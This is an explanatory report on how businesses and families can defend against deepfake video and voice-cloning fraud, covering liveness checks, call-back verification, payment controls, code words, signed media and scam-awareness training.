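In Firc and colleagues' experiment, passive detection worked much better when callers had to move. Averaging the detector's scores over several random actions raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.988. This is good evidence for combining a detector with in-call checks, although the test was small.

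### What a pass or failure justifies

A failed check is a good reason to stop the call and make no payment, but it does not prove fraud. Firc and colleagues' complete system wrongly rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). If one caller in 1,000 were fake, a system with that error rate would flag about 111 genuine callers for each impostor. A company can accept those false alarms if they only cause a short delay while someone confirms the request.

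Refusing the check or ending the call abruptly should have the same consequence. The recording that Hong Kong police described in the Arup case could not have responded to a request to turn sideways, but the fraudsters could still have blamed the connection or left the call.

A pass justifies less, because the same system missed 2.8% of attacks, or two out of 72. If an employee thinks a request is as likely to be fraudulent as genuine before the check, a pass at those rates still leaves about a 3% chance that the caller is a deepfake. For a payment the size of Arup's HK$200 million, the expected loss would be about HK$6 million. The risk could be higher with a program built to beat the check.

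A real face also doesn't establish who someone is or what they may authorise. An impostor using their own face would pass every test here, as could the supposed lawyer who collected the money in the Singapore fraud. Passing is enough to continue the conversation, but a payment still needs call-back verification, which means confirming the request through a number or channel already known to belong to the supposed sender.

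## Confirming a request outside the call

As early as June 2023, Lyu recommended contacting the real person. On the Barclay Damon podcast, he said that a viewer who sees someone say something unexpected can "pick up the phone, ask for that right person" and expose the fake "within a matter of seconds". He was talking about low-effort fakes rather than payments, but the method doesn't depend on picture quality, because a better deepfake doesn't change who answers the real person's phone.

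In early 2024, in Futurum Careers' *Siwei Lyu Podcast Script*, Lyu gave the example of a fraudulent call from "somebody you know" who wants a loan sent to a particular account. He gave no procedure for handling such a call. In February 2026 he predicted "triple-checking", but WPTV's report does not explain what the three checks would be. Lyu is not known to have given businesses a payment procedure, so the detailed rules below come from police, regulators, accountants and other advisers.

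### Calling back

For a call-back, the employee ends the call, finds the supposed sender's number in a directory that existed before the request, and asks that person to confirm the amount and the receiving account. *Deepfakes and Vishing*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns people never to use contact details, links or QR codes from the suspicious message. If a known contact writes from a new number, the FBI's December 2025 alert *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* recommends confirming the change through a channel the recipient already trusts.

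The number provides the evidence here, not the voice that answers. Voice cloning makes a familiar voice weak proof, and a call-back can still reach the criminals in several ways:

- **A search result.** In July 2026 the FBI warned that sponsored search results for its own complaints website usually lead to imitators. An internal company directory is safer than a web search.
- **An incoming call.** The same notice mentions faked caller ID. If "head office" rings the employee to confirm a payment, the number on the screen proves little.
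- **A stolen account.** Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes criminals who take over a relative's social media account and answer the call-back there in a cloned voice.
- **An open line.** The British campaign Friends Against Scams recommends calling back from a different phone, because criminals can sometimes keep the original line open.

Calling to confirm a request can help protect the money even after it has been transferred. A finance employee in China's Shaanxi province transferred 1.86 million yuan (US$258,000) after seeing a deepfake video of her boss. A phone call to the real boss exposed the fraud, and police arranged an emergency freeze on much of the money, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *How CPAs can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud*.

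### The Hong Kong transfers as a worked example

The Arup employee sent HK$200 million in 15 transfers, an average of HK$13.3 million (about US$1.7 million) each. If all the transfers had been equal, a call to head office would have protected these amounts at different points:

| Time of the call | Already sent | Not yet sent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first transfer | HK$0 | HK$200.0 million |
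| After the first transfer | HK$13.3 million | HK$186.7 million |
| After one transfer to each of the five accounts | HK$66.7 million | HK$133.3 million |
| After all 15 transfers | HK$200.0 million | HK$0 |

The employee checked with the company only at the last of these points, as Fortune (2024) reported.

A second approver could also have refused to release the first transfer. But police told The Standard that the fraudsters had instructed other employees to attend the meeting too, and an approver who had watched the same fake finance chief might have confirmed the payment in good faith. If a fake deceives any one employee 20% of the time, two people who judge separately would both approve 4% of fraudulent requests. If both rely on the same meeting, the figure could be close to 20%. The second approver should therefore make a separate call-back instead of asking the first employee whether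 the meeting seemed genuine.

If a company requires a second approval for payments above a limit, the limit should apply to the total of all payments from the same request. With a limit of HK$15 million per transfer, an average transfer in this case would have gone through without a second approval.

A hold on new payees delays payments to accounts that the company has not paid before. If all five accounts were new to Arup, a hold would have delayed the first transfer to each. But if it covered only the first payment to an account, the other ten transfers, worth HK$133.3 million, could have gone through without delay once the hold ended. The Standard reported that the employee made all 15 transfers within a week and discovered the fraud only afterwards. A 24-hour hold could therefore have expired before anyone became suspicious, so the hold should end only when someone completes a call-back.

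Criminals can also persuade staff to skip all these rules. Miller (2026), in *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*, reports that US prosecutors charged three people in November 2026 over an alleged $129 million fraud that used deepfakes and voice cloning to impersonate executives and lawyers. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, notes that the fake lawyer gave the victim a reason not to ask anyone else. A lawyer's demand for secrecy is especially effective because real legal work is often confidential.

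The consultancy PwC recommends a rule against carrying out critical actions through a single channel, "even during live video interactions". PwC's *Outthinking deepfakes* also advises companies to let staff pause a request without fear of delaying business. The person who asks for a payment must not be able to waive the rule, because an impostor will claim whatever powers the real executive has. In the Journal of Accountancy, the forensic accountant Clay Kniepmann suggests staging mock deepfake attacks to see which employees comply with the fake request. Such a test can show whether staff follow the rule when a senior person tells them not to.

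### Code words for families

Advisers commonly recommend that families agree on a secret word in advance and ask for it when someone calls asking for urgent help. The FBI and FINRA suggest this, as do Hong Kong police, according to Chin (2025), in *[AI Scams] What you see or hear may not be real!*. The police also advise checking any transfer through several channels and calling the force's anti-scam hotline.

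Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends sharing a safe word in person and memorising it. Hany Farid, who has a code word with his wife, likes the idea because it is simple and hard to defeat, as long as people remember to ask. He suggests that relatives test each other occasionally, because a word they rarely use is easy to forget.

The hardest part may be remembering to check the caller's identity. Scammers cloned the voice of Jennifer DeStefano's 15-year-old daughter and claimed to have kidnapped the girl. DeStefano later told a US Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a desperate relative to check their identity. The scam failed without any code word because she learned from outside the call that her daughter was safe on a ski trip.

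Sources disagree on how to choose the word. TechRadar repeats the BBC's suggestion to use an inside joke, while Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid AI scams* recommends something not specific to the family. The bank's advice is safer if criminals have broken into a relative's account, where old messages may reveal nicknames and family stories. An unrelated phrase is harder to remember, so Farid's practice tests matter more. Relatives should also keep the word out of their messages. One Scientific American editor had to choose a new question and answer after a family member typed the answer into a group chat.

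Another editor and his brother use an authenticator app that shows both of them the same changing six-digit code. One brother asks for the code, the other gives the first three digits, and the brother who asked replies with the last three. An impostor has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing either half, and overhearing an old code doesn't help. The method could still fail if an impostor spoke to both brothers at once and passed the digits between them.

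Companies can use code words too, as Satish Lalchand of Deloitte suggests in the Journal of Accountancy. But a code word cannot replace the call-back, because a word that a whole department knows is more likely to leak, and even a genuine colleague may have no authority to order the payment.

### What signed media can prove

All these checks work only if people remember to use them under pressure. In his December 2025 essay, Lyu expected defence to depend instead on "infrastructure-level protections", because the visible differences between real and synthetic people keep shrinking and content spreads faster than anyone can verify it. His examples were cryptographically signed media, AI tools that follow the C2PA standard, and forensic software such as his own DeepFake-o-Meter.

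His proposals had changed over the previous two years. In the 2023 podcast, he wanted governments to make AI companies watermark what their systems produce. In *Wrestling with the deepfakes*, Lyu (2024) put more weight on verifying genuine media, either with invisible watermarks or by storing a signature of each recording when the camera makes it. He argued that detection alone was not enough, because compression weakens detectors, attackers can evade them, and results often come too late. Marking genuine media has a practical advantage over marking fakes, because a company can sign its own videos even if criminals choose software that adds no watermark.

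C2PA provides a common format for provenance, a signed record of where a file came from and how someone edited it. In outline, it works like this:

1. A camera or editing program records how it created or changed the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the content, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and calculates the hash again. If someone has altered the content, the two hashes differ.

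A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the content has not changed since. A camera can sign a recording of a screen showing a deepfake, so the signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. A missing record proves little, since many genuine files never had one and some websites remove them.

eWeek's *AI Face Cloning* says C2PA "does not authenticate the person making a request during a live call". A face swap normally reaches the meeting as new frames from a virtual camera, so the employee has no signed file to check. If the camera signed the live picture, the signature would identify a device or an account, not the person using it. Signed originals would not have exposed the Hong Kong fraud either, because the fraudsters started with real public footage and nobody in the meeting was checking where it came from.

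Signatures would be more useful on the payment order. A finance chief could sign the amount and the receiving account with a key on a personal device, and the payment system could reject any large transfer without that signature. Even a perfect copy of the chief's face would then not be enough to authorise one. This fits eWeek's advice to separate communication from authorisation, so that a video call can explain a payment but cannot approve it. The control would still fail if criminals stole the device or tricked the real finance chief into signing.

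Meeting software can supply some evidence of identity. In 2025, the Journal of Accountancy described tools that look for deepfakes in Zoom calls, and others that check whether a participant's connection is secure and seems to come from the right place. It also quoted Jonathan Marks, a forensic accountant at BDO, who recommended platforms with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These features can make it harder for criminals to enter a company's own meetings. They offer less protection when criminals host the meeting and choose its settings, and a criminal with a stolen account may pass the login check.

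Replacing human judgement with software is not enough if the software also relies on a face. A court in Changsha, China, convicted a student who had used AI to turn victims' photos into moving videos that passed a payment platform's face check. He used the victims' verification codes to reset their payment passwords, and his accomplices took more than 50,000 yuan from three people in under four months. *大学生用“AI人脸伪造视频”盗刷5万余元 起底新型黑灰产业链* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, also shows how such videos can meet random prompts. The operator prepares clips of the face blinking or turning, then presses the button for whichever movement the system requests.

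### The New York Assembly testimony

Lyu made broader proposals to two committees of the New York State Assembly on 14 October 2025. Nealon (2025), in *Lyu urges protections against AI scams in Assembly testimony*, lists five:

- **Transparency:** companies should tell the public what data they collect, how they use it and who receives it.
- **Data minimization:** companies should collect only what they strictly need.
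- **Accountability:** the state should create independent guidelines and rules for auditing AI systems, to prevent misuse of personal information.
- **Practical defences:** people need reliable tools for detecting AI-generated media and methods for removing certain user data from AI models.
- **Public education:** the state should invest in it, especially for teenagers and older adults.

He said these proposals were relevant to fraud because images and voice recordings collected without adequate safeguards can be used to make deepfakes. A company cannot sell a customer's images or voice recordings, or lose them in a data breach, if it never stores them.

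*Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reported that a criminal group in Shandong province bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars per person, then turned the photographs into videos that passed face checks on social media and video apps. Smaller databases would leave less of this material for criminals to trade. But limits on what legitimate companies collect would not have kept the Changsha gang from getting personal information, because it tricked victims into installing software that gave it access.

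Data minimization would have done little to prevent the Hong Kong fraud. The fraudsters built their fakes from publicly available video and audio, according to The Decoder. Senior executives appear in interviews and company presentations, and Lyu says one picture and a few seconds of speech may be enough to make a fake. A company would have to remove almost every recording to make a difference. It would be more useful to limit public details about who approves payments and how to reach them, since those details help criminals choose a target and write a believable request.

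Some of the other proposals have similar limits. Audits apply to companies that obey the law, not to criminals running open-source programs on their own computers. Removing someone's data from a trained model would not stop a face-swap program that takes a new photograph of that person as input. These measures could reduce other misuse of personal data, but someone who receives a payment request today still needs to make the call-back.

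### Training older adults with Deepcover

Lyu had worked on public education for several years before the hearing. He was the lead researcher on Deception Awareness and Resilience Training (DART), a project to help older adults recognise online scams. It received $750,000 from the US National Science Foundation in 2021 and $5 million in 2022, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB-led team receives $5 million to help older adults spot online scams* (2022). The larger grant ended in August 2025. The University at Buffalo's *Online Deception Awareness and Resilience Training (DART)* lists the project's three parts as a web course, a simulated social network for practice, and mobile games.

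The main game, Deepcover, came out in January 2024 as a free app. Players become secret agents and solve puzzles to stop scams. *New app to help older adults spot online scams* (Nealon, 2024) describes a tile-matching game that teaches terms such as "cipher". Anita Nikolich, one of the project's founders, says in NCSA's *Defensive Gaming* that the game repeats short tips so players remember them. She wants people to hang up when they feel pressured, then call a relative and ask for help.

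That advice will remain useful as deepfakes improve. The game also reasonably treats an online friend who never turns on the camera as a danger sign, but players should not conclude that a friend who does appear on camera is real, because romance scammers already alter their faces in live video.

Deepcover has no known published results showing whether players recognise more scams or lose less money. Studies of other training are encouraging:

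| Study | Participants | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 4,201 UK adults | Game about romance scams | Better detection than with written guidance or unrelated material, still significant after four weeks |
| Roy and colleagues | 3,000 people in India | 15-minute game about common scam tactics | Better scam recognition than with awareness videos, still present after 21 days |
| Moore and Hancock | 381 older US adults | One-hour course on false news | Accuracy rose from 64% to 85%, compared with 55% to 57% without the course |

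The two game studies were randomised trials and provide the most relevant evidence. Ofcom's *Harnessing the power of serious games to protect people against romance fraud* (2025) found that players did not become more suspicious of genuine messages. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) found more distrust of genuine offers immediately after training, but this had faded by the 21-day test. That test included only the game and awareness groups, so it had no untrained group for comparison. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) studied news rather than fraud, and its two groups started at different levels.

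None of these studies tested a live call from a convincing copy of someone the participant knew, so they don't contradict Lyu's doubts about whether people can tell that a face or voice is fake. Participants in the game trials learned to recognise suspicious requests and pressure, which can reveal a scam even when the picture is perfect. Training is most likely to help with deepfake calls if it teaches people to stop and contact the real person. A trial could test this by staging a fake call and counting how many participants contact the real person before agreeing to pay.
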